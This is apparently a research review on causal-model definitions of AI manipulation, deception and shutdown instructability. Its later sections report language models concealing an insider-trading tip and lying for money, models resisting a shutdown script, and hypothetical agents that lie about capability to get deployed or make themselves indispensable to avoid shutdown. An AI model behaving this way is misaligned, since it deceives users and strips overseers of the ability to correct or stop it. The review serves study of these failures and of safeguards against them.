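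Farquhar and colleagues observed a milder version of this in a simulated recommender, adapted from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations visited more often. The researchers trained a population of neural networks and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. When they based this selection on a path-specific objective with users' preferences as the delicate variable, preferences still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it shows each user the same topics more often.

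Another of their examples shows how the agent behaves after a delicate variable has changed. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. If the objective always treats the person as still on the path, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. The researchers then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and afterwards it deliberately took the short path.

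They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it is less welcome in a recommender. Suppose the designers reset the baseline at each visit to the user's current opinion. After the stirring post has shifted a user's opinion, the shifted opinion becomes the baseline for the next visit. The stirring post then scores 0.50 against 0.40 for the calm one, so the recommender benefits from a change that it caused but did not plan.

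Two remedies for reward tampering are also path-specific objectives. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function at its present value, and counterfactual feedback holds it at the value it would have had under a safe policy. Both therefore depend on stability, and Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged this dependence. The TI-ignoring agent that crossed the rock tile on its way to the diamond shows what happens without stability.

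### Penalising the change itself

An *impact measure* is a penalty for moving a variable away from a baseline. The agent maximises

$$E[U - \lambda\,\delta(O, O_{\bar d})],$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the actual and baseline opinions and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. (Carey writes the objective with a plus sign, so there $\lambda$ has to be negative.) With the calm post as the baseline and a distance of 1 between the two opinions, the calm post scores 0.30 and the stirring post scores $0.50 - \lambda$. The recommender therefore switches to the calm post once the penalty exceeds 0.20. The table uses a penalty of 0.40.

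| Objective | Calm post | Stirring post | Opinion shifts | Control incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| Clicks with opinion held at the baseline | 0.30 | 0.35 | yes | no |
| Clicks minus the penalty | 0.30 | 0.10 | no | yes |

The control incentive in the last row is present because the calm post would score $0.40 - 0.40 = 0$ instead of 0.30 if the user's opinion shifted. The recommender already had a control incentive on opinion, but it used to gain from the shift and now gains from preventing it. In the version where clicks don't depend on opinion, the penalty creates a control incentive that wasn't there before, because it adds an arrow from opinion to the utility in the diagram.

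An agent that gains by keeping opinions fixed may interfere with changes it did not cause. Suppose a campaign elsewhere will shift the user's opinion unless the recommender shows a rebuttal, which users click on only 20% of the time. If the penalty applies to any departure from the user's original opinion, the calm post scores $0.40 - 0.40 = 0$, the stirring post scores $0.50 - 0.40 = 0.10$, and the rebuttal scores 0.20, so the recommender shows the rebuttal. The designers might want this if the campaign is extremist propaganda, but the recommender would do the same if the user were about to be persuaded by good evidence.

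The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the opinion the user would have held after the calm post, it already includes the campaign's effect. The rebuttal is now penalized because it keeps the user from changing their mind, and it scores $0.20 - 0.40 = -0.20$. The stirring post is not penalized, because the user's opinion would have shifted anyway, so it has the highest score, 0.50.

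Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers worry that a system will deliberately alter people's preferences. Users can still discover new interests, and the system has no incentive to stop them. An impact measure is more suitable when designers know how a variable such as user opinion should behave and want to prevent any deviation, whoever causes it. His example is a recommender that should suppress content from politically motivated creators who lead users to extremism. The impact measure then needs a baseline that the creators have not already influenced, such as the user's original opinion.

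### Estimating the baseline opinion

Both remedies combine the actual decision with the opinion the baseline would have produced, so they use cross-world quantities. The designers have to estimate these from other data, which is the *identifiability* problem.

For a single decision, they can sometimes do this by experiment. In the political feed, users who see political posts click 3 times on average if they stay calm and 8 times if they are agitated. Apolitical posts leave 80% of users calm and 20% agitated. Weighting the click averages by these proportions gives $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 8 = 4$, which is the score of political posts with opinions held at the apolitical baseline. The calculation relies on the SCIM's assumption that the background variables are independent, and it requires some users to stay calm after seeing political posts. The stirring post shifts every user's opinion,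 so ordinary click data cannot supply its score of 0.35.

The objective is harder to compute when the system makes several decisions. Suppose an engaging first post makes a user spend longer on the site, and the extra time affects both their later clicks and their later opinions. The objective should count the effect on clicks but hold opinions at the baseline. Computing it would require the same user to have spent the longer time on the site when we determine their clicks and the shorter time when we determine their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues use a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to show that experiments cannot identify such effects. A simulation can identify them because it makes the necessary extra assumptions.

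They suggest three ways to approximate the baseline:

- simulate how the variable would develop under a trusted policy, which they consider the most principled option;
- use a rule for how the variable normally develops;
- keep the variable at its present value.

A baseline that does not depend on the agent's decision removes the control incentive even if it is inaccurate, but the inaccuracy can change which post the agent chooses. Suppose unshifted users clicked on the stirring post only 25% of the time. The calm post would score higher (0.30 to 0.25) if it were the baseline, but the stirring post would score higher (0.50 to 0.40) if the stirring post were the baseline instead.

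Impact measures can avoid this problem. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure, instead of comparing each user's opinions under both. However, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a recommender moved a thousand users from left to right and a thousand similar users from right to left, the distribution would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

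Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, estimate preferences from records a platform would already have, namely the lists of items users saw and the items they chose. They assume a known rule for how preferences produce choices, in which users tend to choose the items that best match their current preferences. A neural network is trained to infer, from each user's history, the preferences that best predict the user's next choice under this rule. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers take a list it proposes, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

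Their two baselines are the preferences users had at the start and the preferences users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Their penalised recommender maximises the sum of three engagement scores for the items users choose, one under users' current preferences and one under each baseline.

Because nobody can observe real preferences directly, the researchers tested the method on simulated users. They trained the network on 7,500 interaction histories of ten steps each. The table shows the average total scores of three recommenders trained and evaluated with access to the simulation's true workings.

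| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the long term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable, but the items they ended up choosing had almost no value by their original standards. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat and largely prevented this shift. The recommender that optimised only the next step caused the same kind of shift to a lesser degree, so a short horizon alone was not enough to prevent it.

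The method also worked when the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model of users, without access to the simulation's true workings. The penalised recommender had a true combined score of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was too high, at 7.17, but still well below its estimate of 15.15 for the penalised one.

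These results show that the estimates can work when the assumed rule for how users make choices is right or nearly right. The researchers deliberately built a simulation that rewards the recommender for shifting preferences, so the results do not indicate how often real recommenders do this. Real preferences may also depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to learn.

Carey proposes using such estimates to calculate hypothetical clicks for a path-specific objective. The penalised recommender is closer to an impact measure, because a path still leads from its decisions through users' actual preferences to its objective. Those preferences determine what users choose, and all three of the recommender's scores depend on those choices. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system penalised only for departures from initial preferences would act to keep users' preferences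 from changing.

### What else manipulation might require

A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has a control incentive on students' beliefs, and needs one to be useful. Few people would call it manipulative, particularly if the students had asked for its help. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this example and argues that notions of manipulation draw on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

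They hold that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, though they expect training incentives to cause much of it in practice. A poorly trained system may never act on its incentives, and a system with random parameters could manipulate somebody by chance. Language models can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating their training text. Still, the expected role of training incentives is a reason to remove them, even if the definition of manipulation does not mention them.

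Requiring intent keeps accidents from counting as manipulation. Without this requirement, a system that tries actions at random during training would count as manipulative if it took a single covert, harmful action that happened to benefit it. But applying the requirement involves establishing how the system chose its action, and researchers do not agree on how to measure that.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. On their account, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. It is less clear what people would have to know, since they might be unaware of how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or whether it exists. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy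 for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Defining harm raises the baseline problem again. One could say that a recommender harms users if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, but "without it" could mean random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Users might also have become more polarised without the recommender, and whether that makes polarisation an acceptable baseline is a political question.

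The recommender with the path-specific objective would be a borderline case. It has no control incentive on opinion and does not intend to shift it, so it is not manipulative under a definition that requires a control incentive or intent. It might be manipulative under a definition based only on covert and harmful influence, if the stirring post changes users' minds without their realising it and the change is bad for them.

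Recent experiments on manipulation use causal comparisons without influence diagrams. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) builds all four concepts into its design. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to steer people towards a harmful option, with points for success, and to reason about each person's beliefs and vulnerabilities before replying. Participants did not know this objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar manipulative system but intervenes on covertness, testing whether an interface that discloses manipulation reduces the change in users' beliefs.

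*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates the process of manipulation from its outcome. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, which makes it a harm even if it fails. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, people discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same goal but not those instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group instead read information cards, which also favoured one side.

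The model could change participants' beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was, which is a reason not to treat the number of manipulative messages as a measure of their effect. The comparison with the control group doesn't isolate that effect either, because a conversation can change someone's mind through good arguments as well as through manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". To isolate the effect of the manipulation, they would need to know what each participant would have believed after hearing the same arguments without the manipulative techniques. That effect is path-specific and has its own identification problem.

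## Deception defined by intent and false belief

Deception leaves a person with a false belief, which manipulation doesn't have to do. A formal definition of deception therefore has to cover what both parties believe. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one that combines the test for intent described earlier with a definition of belief based on behaviour.

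### Why two agents need a causal game

The diagrams so far have a single agent and treat everyone else as ordinary variables with fixed functions. This works for a user who clicks out of habit, but not for someone who would read a message differently if they knew how the sender had chosen it. A *causal game* is a CID with several decision-makers, each with its own decisions and utilities. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by giving the arrows of multi-agent influence diagrams a causal meaning. Each agent's best policy may depend on the others' policies, so the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

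Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A rival sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The rival earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the rival doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

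In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the rival attacks only signallers that retreat. The table compares always defending with the honest policy of retreating when weak.

| Signaller's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the rival were certain to hold back | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

In another equilibrium, every signaller retreats and the rival attacks only those that defend. Deception is therefore a property of a pair of policies rather than of the game.

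Carey and colleagues explain that the effect of an intervention in a causal game also depends on whether it happens before or after the agents choose their policies. Suppose an intervention forces every signaller to retreat. If the rival has already chosen its policy, it attacks them all and is right 10% of the time. If it learns about the intervention first, it knows that retreating reveals nothing, so it attacks nobody and is right 90% of the time.

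### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates Ward and colleagues' definition of belief. An agent believes a proposition $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would act differently if it observed that $\phi$ is false. If it would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour does not reveal what it believes about $\phi$.

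No agent can believe both $\phi$ and its negation under this definition. Its action would have to match both what it would do on observing $\phi$ and what it would do on observing the negation. Those two actions would then be the same, so the agent would believe neither.

When a weak signaller defends, the rival holds back, as it would have if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If it had observed that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. Under this definition, the rival therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. An ordinary description would be more cautious about attributing that belief, because the rival may know that one defender in ten is weak and hold back because a defender is probably strong.

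### The three conditions

A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about $\phi$ if

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

A weak signaller that always defends meets all three. It intends the rival to hold back, because the honest policy would average 3.0 instead of 2.8 if the rival were certain to do so, which beats the 2.9 from always defending. The rival falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller itself would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour reveals no belief about its strength, and it counts as not believing that it is strong. (Sahbane and colleagues write at this step that it does not believe it is *weak*, which is presumably a slip.)

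The last condition is weaker than knowing that $\phi$ is false. A signaller that defended without ever checking its own strength would also meet it, like a salesman who doesn't care whether his claims are true.

Small changes to the game make each condition fail in turn. Every row below concerns a weak signaller that defends.

| Change to the game | Intends the rival's decision | Rival falsely believes "strong" | Signaller does not believe "strong" | Deception |
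|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak signallers prefer to defend | no | yes | yes | no |
| Signaller misreads its own strength | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rival can keep watch | yes | no | yes | no |

Suppose defending suits weak signallers too, so that always defending averages 3.0. The honest policy would average only 2.9, even if the rival were certain to hold back. The signaller therefore has a reason to defend other than misleading the rival, so under the definition it misleads the rival only by accident. This is questionable, because a weak signaller still gains 2 from the rival's mistake. The problem comes from the definition of intent, under which the recommender also did not intend to shift opinions, even though it gained most of its extra clicks by doing so.

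**Sincere error.** Now suppose that retreating earns 1 for both types and that a weak signaller loses 3 by defending. The signaller completely trusts a gauge of its own strength. If the gauge shows "strong", the signaller expects 2 from defending and 1 from retreating, so it defends. It does this only to keep the rival away, since it would retreat and expect 3 if the rival were certain to hold back. If the gauge is wrong, both the rival and the signaller end up with a false belief, and the signaller would have retreated if it had observed its own weakness.

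**Concealment.** The last variant gives the rival in the original game a third option, keeping watch, which always earns it 0.95 and doesn't harm the signaller. When every signaller defends, holding back earns the rival only 0.9 on average, so it keeps watch. It would have held back if it had observed strength and attacked if it had observed weakness. Because it does neither, it has no belief about the signaller's strength. The signaller has the same policy, motive and payoff as before, but it has only kept the rival ignorant. If keeping watch earned 0.85, the rival would hold back and would count as deceived.

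Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is deception. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), some count preventing a person from acquiring a true belief as deception. A company whose chatbot hid a product's defects might satisfy Ward and colleagues' definition of deception if customers bought the product, but not if they became suspicious and ordered an inspection.

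### Deceiving someone with a barricade

Behaviour can also count as deception under this definition when nobody has communicated anything. Suppose the rival can't see whether the signaller defends, and an open road adds 0.9 to the value of any attack. An attack is then worth $0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0$ on average and holding back is worth 0.9, so the rival attacks. It would have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong, so it counts as believing that the signaller is weak.

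The signaller now blocks the road whether it is strong or weak, at a small loss of utility. An attack is worth only 0.1, so the rival holds back. The rival would still attack if it observed weakness, so it now counts as believing that the signaller is strong, even though its estimate of the probability of this has stayed at 90%. If the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold. It blocked the road to make the rival hold back, the rival "believes" something false, and the signaller's behaviour reveals no belief of its own.

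Few people would call this deception. The definition requires the signaller to cause the rival's *decision* and uses that decision as evidence of belief, so it cannot distinguish a change in the rival's beliefs from a change in which action is worth taking. A definition based on the rival's probabilities would avoid this problem, but an observer would need more than the rival's choice in this one game to apply that definition.

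### Lies, true statements and honesty

The signaller in the war game deceives its rival without stating anything. Starace and colleagues point out that true statements and strategic omissions can also deceive, and cite work in which language models worded legislation in misleading but literally accurate ways. They distinguish deception from persuasion by whether the influencing agent itself acts as though the claim were true.

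A lie that fools nobody is not deception under this definition. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example that ordinary causal games can't represent, because such games assume that all the agents know which game they are playing. An AI system, which is highly capable with probability 0.1, reports its capability to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The system wants to be deployed. It thinks that the human cannot see its capability and wants to deploy only weak systems, so it always reports low capability. In fact, the human can see its capability and is testing for honesty, with a payoff of 1 for deploying an honest system and −5 for deploying a dishonest one. The human therefore rejects a highly capable system that reports low capability.

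That system lied, but the human had no false belief about its capability. A safety tester would still want to record the attempt. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition of deception that covers deliberate attempts "whether successful or not".

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness by representing an agent's beliefs as its own causal model of the world. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model. In the paper's example, a system is trained on an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system might learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The difference would appear only on code with faults too subtle for the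 engineer to notice.

They prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, this risk remains under any training method that depends only on behaviour and treats all agents that perform optimally in training the same. The resulting system is dishonest, but it does not necessarily deceive the engineer, who had already judged the faulty code to be correct. Removing deception would therefore not guarantee honesty.

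### Removing the intent to deceive

A path-specific objective can remove the signaller's incentive to influence the rival. During training, Sahbane and colleagues deleted the arrow from the signaller's decision to the rival's decision. The signaller's only reward was then the 1 it earned for choosing the action that suited its type, so it learned to retreat when weak. With no path through the rival's decision, the signaller could not intend to cause that decision, so under the definition it could not deceive the rival.

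As with the recommender, the effect can remain after the incentive has gone. If weak signallers prefer to defend, they still defend under the new objective, and the rival makes the same mistake.

The method also removes useful influence. In a second game, a signaller sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number to a target, who bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. The target benefits from trusting the reports, because even a signaller that exploits this trust reports correctly 90% of the time. When the method deleted the path, the signaller could not gain anything and learned nothing.

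Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, which tests each new policy for deception and keeps the previous one if the new policy fails.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive, highest reward | deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objective | honest, best honest reward | not deceptive, lower reward |
| Shielding | honest, best honest reward | honest, best honest reward |

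Shielding needs an initial safe policy. Here it also checked every possible state of the game, which would be impractical in a large environment. The researchers kept the other player's policy fixed and chose games whose best policies are easy to work out by hand. The results show that the definition can be computed, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work as a safeguard for a language model.

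### Language models with unclear beliefs

The definition is hard to apply to a language model because the model's apparent beliefs change so easily. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. The paper warns that a change of context can alter a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

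Researchers often respond by dropping part of the definition. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) avoids assumptions about what models believe and looks for observable behaviour that could mislead. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead looks for statements that the model believes to be false, ignoring intent and misleading truths. Its condition on the speaker is stricter than that of Ward and colleagues, who require only that the speaker not believe the claim, but it sets no condition on the listener.

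*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates why intent matters with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and denies it, but not in order to mislead anyone. A language model's random choice of words can similarly produce a false answer without any intent to mislead. In tests, two current open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, sometimes gave false answers even though they had given the true answer a higher score.

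Shkolnikov also tested whether the chance to mislead someone made models more inclined to conceal information. Each model played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip and was asked in a manager's report whether it had received non-public information. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This comparison resembles the subtractive test for intent, because a manager who already knows cannot be misled. Both figures are averages, and the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. The difference for Gemma was 59 points with positively framed questions but only 8 with negatively framed ones, and for Qwen it fell from 25 points to 1.

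The evidence about the models' goals was less clear. Instructing Gemma to maximise returns strengthened its preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. An agent pursuing returns should have become less inclined to conceal the tip when doing so cost it money. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs properly fell short.

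*Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes an informal experiment in which GPT-5 could secure a budget of \$4 million by lying or accept \$3 million by telling the truth. The model lied 26% of the time when telling the truth meant losing money it already had, but 2% of the time when lying meant gaining money. The final amounts were the same in both cases, so a utility function based on them alone cannot explain both rates. Any test for intent that used such a function would model the agent incorrectly.

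### Deception that training produced without a goal

A trained system might mislead people without representing that as a goal. Suppose a small network learns the war game by trial and error, and its designers then freeze it. It always defends, because defending earned more reward in training, but it makes no predictions about rivals. If an experimenter guarantees that the rival will hold back, the frozen network keeps defending, so under the behavioural test it has no intent and therefore does not deceive. If training continued under the same guarantee, the network would learn to retreat when weak, which earns 3 instead of 2. By the same test, then, the network and its training process together do intend the rival to hold back.

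The verdict therefore depends on what counts as the agent. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition includes the network together with its training process but excludes the frozen network, which is what the rival faces.

*AI Deception* (2023) avoids the question by defining deceptive behaviour as systematically causing false beliefs in order to promote some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not require the system to have a goal of producing those beliefs, so the frozen network qualifies. Shkolnikov accepts this definition for classifying risks but considers it too coarse to explain why a model misled someone. He argues that even evidence that a model favours concealment because concealment misleads does not show whether the underlying objective came from the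 prompt, the training data or the model itself. In his trading experiment, explicitly telling the models to hide the source of the tip raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only an objective and a reason to hide it.

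## Shutdown: following instructions and shutting down when needed

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study whether people can switch an agent off, which the definitions of incentive, intent and deception do not settle. They define *shutdown instructability*, a behavioural variant of corrigibility, and prove that an agent with this property does not harm its user on average. They also define *shutdown alignment*, the property of shutting down at the right times whether or not anyone has asked, and study when one property implies the other.

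### The shutdown problem

A *shutdown problem* is a SCIM in which one agent makes two decisions and which contains a path

$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U.$$

The dashed arrows may pass through other variables. The five on the path are

- $D_1$, what the agent does before the human chooses whether to stop it;
- $H$, the human's request, where $H=0$ asks the agent to shut down;
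- $D_2$, what the agent does about the request;
- $S$, which is 0 if the agent and any subagents have shut down;
- $U$, the human's utility.

In most of the earlier examples, the agent maximised $U$. Here, $U$ measures how well things go for the human, and the agent may be pursuing something else.

Because $D_2$ is separate from $S$, the model can represent an agent that tries to shut down but can't, perhaps because it built subagents at $D_1$ that keep running. It can also represent a human who pulls the plug, so that $S=0$ whatever the agent decides. The model places no restriction on how the human chooses $H$, so it covers people who are careless or misled. The off-switch game, an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumed that the human was at least roughly rational.

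The shutdown problem includes only one request, but a modeller can treat each moment of a longer interaction as a separate shutdown problem, with $D_1$ representing everything the agent has done so far. Carey and Everitt expect this simple case to be the key to the general one, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

A policy is *beneficial* if $E_\pi[U] \ge 0$. The modeller can add a constant to $U$ so that zero stands for whatever level of utility they consider acceptable.

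Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation ($L=1$) and half would be better off without it ($L=0$). The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user ($M=1$) or not ($M=0$). After seeing the user's request, it chooses whether to carry on ($O=1$) or stop ($O=0$). The remaining variables are

$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad U = S(2L-1).$$

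The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so $H$ is 1 if exactly one of $M$ and $L$ is 1. Without manipulation, $H=L$, and the users who ask the chatbot to stop are the ones who don't value the conversation. Manipulation reverses every request. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0 to both.

Suppose the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone and does as users ask. Carey and Everitt call this policy "respect-obey". Users who value the conversation get 1 and the others get 0, for an average of 1/2.

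### Obedience, vigilance and caution

**Obedience.** An agent is obedient if

$$P_\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1.$$

This rules out agents that ignore requests, such as a chatbot that opens a new window to continue the conversation after the user closes the old one.

The intervention $do(H=0)$ matters when requests to stop are rare. Suppose every user values the conversation, and the chatbot never manipulates and never stops. Nobody asks it to stop, so it never ignores a request, but it would ignore one if it received one. It is therefore not obedient, but it meets a weaker condition, *obedience on distribution*, which requires only that $P_\pi(H=0, S\neq 0)=0$.

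Experiments on language models have tested something close to obedience, since the researchers impose the shutdown request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer more problems anyway. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting, o3 resisted 2% of the time and Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told to put shutdown above everything else.

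Thorstad considers this weak evidence about how models would behave in dangerous situations, because nothing harmful was at stake. He also notes that another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Under the formal definition, however, even a 2% resistance rate counts as disobedience, and no finite number of trials could show that a model obeys with probability 1.

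**Vigilance.** An obedient agent is of little use to people who do not ask it to stop when they should. The human is vigilant if

$$E_\pi[U \mid pa^H] < E_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \;\Longrightarrow\; H=0,$$

where $pa^H$ is the information the human has when choosing $H$. In words, the human asks for shutdown whenever, as far as they can tell, shutdown would be better than what is going to happen. An agent *ensures vigilance* if this holds with probability 1 under its policy. The condition closes the loophole of talking people out of asking.

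A human who knows nothing can still be vigilant by always asking for shutdown. Information about what the agent plans to do lets people stay vigilant while asking for shutdown less often.

The outcome being compared with forced shutdown includes the user's request and the agent's reaction to it. Under respect-obey, a user with $L=0$ asks the chatbot to stop and it stops, so the user gets 0, the same as under forced shutdown. The two sides of the inequality are equal, so the condition does not require anything of this user. If the same user kept quiet, the chatbot would carry on and the user would get −1. The inequality would then hold, and the user would not be vigilant.

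**Caution.** An agent is cautious if

$$E_\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

Without the caution condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an assistant might move all of a user's records into a format only it can read. Leaving it running then gives the user a utility of −1, but shutting it down would give −3. The user is vigilant, since they are right not to request shutdown, and the assistant would obey if they did. The assistant fails only on caution, because the user's expected utility under shutdown is $E_\pi[U_{S=0}]=-3$.

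Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without disutility. Their formula is weaker because it rules out disutility only on average. If shutting down an assistant caused half of its users a disutility of 3 and left the other half with a lasting benefit of 3, the average would be zero, so the assistant would count as cautious even though it was indispensable to half of its users.

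An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. It is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and is obedient on distribution.

### Shutting down without waiting for a request

Instructability needs somebody to be watching, which is impractical for an agent that often works unsupervised. Some proposals would instead have an AI system act on its overseer's values without waiting for instructions. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if

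$$E_\pi[U \mid pa^H] < E_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \;\Longrightarrow\; P_\pi(S=0 \mid pa^H)=1$$

for every $pa^H$ that can occur. The inequality is the same as in the definition of vigilance, but the agent now has to shut down, instead of the human having to ask. An aligned agent may also shut down when it doesn't need to.

Instructability provably implies alignment, and both provably lead to a benefit. Let $A$ be the set of possible values of $pa^H$ for which the inequality holds.

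1. A vigilant human asks for shutdown at every value in $A$.
2. An obedient agent then shuts down, so an instructable policy is shutdown aligned.
3. Forcing an agent to shut down when it was going to anyway changes nothing. For every value in $A$, therefore, $E_\pi[U \mid pa^H] = E_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$.
4. For every value outside $A$, $E_\pi[U \mid pa^H] \ge E_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$, because otherwise the value would be in $A$.
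5. Averaging over all the values gives $E_\pi[U] \ge E_\pi[U_{S=0}]$, and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

If a policy is aligned and cautious, the argument starts at step 3, so these two properties together also imply a benefit. Step 2 uses only requests that actually occur, so weak instructability is enough for both results.

Step 3 also has a consequence that Carey and Everitt do not mention. The values in $A$ are by definition those at which the two expectations differ, but under an aligned policy the expectations are equal at those values, so $A$ must be empty. A policy is therefore aligned exactly when the human, whatever they know, never expects to do better with the agent shut down than with what it is going to do. Under such a policy the human is automatically vigilant, even if they never ask for anything, so a policy is weakly instructable exactly when it is aligned,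 cautious and obedient on distribution.

### The chatbot's eight policies

The chatbot can manipulate the user or not, and in either case it can respond to the request in four ways: obey it ($o=h$), do the opposite ($o=1-h$), always stop ($o=0$) or always carry on ($o=1$). Carey and Everitt discuss respect-obey and "manipulate-invert", which manipulates the user and then does the opposite of the request. The table, calculated here from the definitions, covers all eight policies.

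| Policy | Average utility | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Instructable | Aligned | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=0$, $o=h$ | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $m=0$, $o=1-h$ | −1/2 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| $m=0$, $o=0$ | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $m=0$, $o=1$ | 0 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| $m=1$, $o=h$ | −1/2 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
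| $m=1$, $o=1-h$ | 1/2 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| $m=1$, $o=0$ | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $m=1$, $o=1$ | 0 | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

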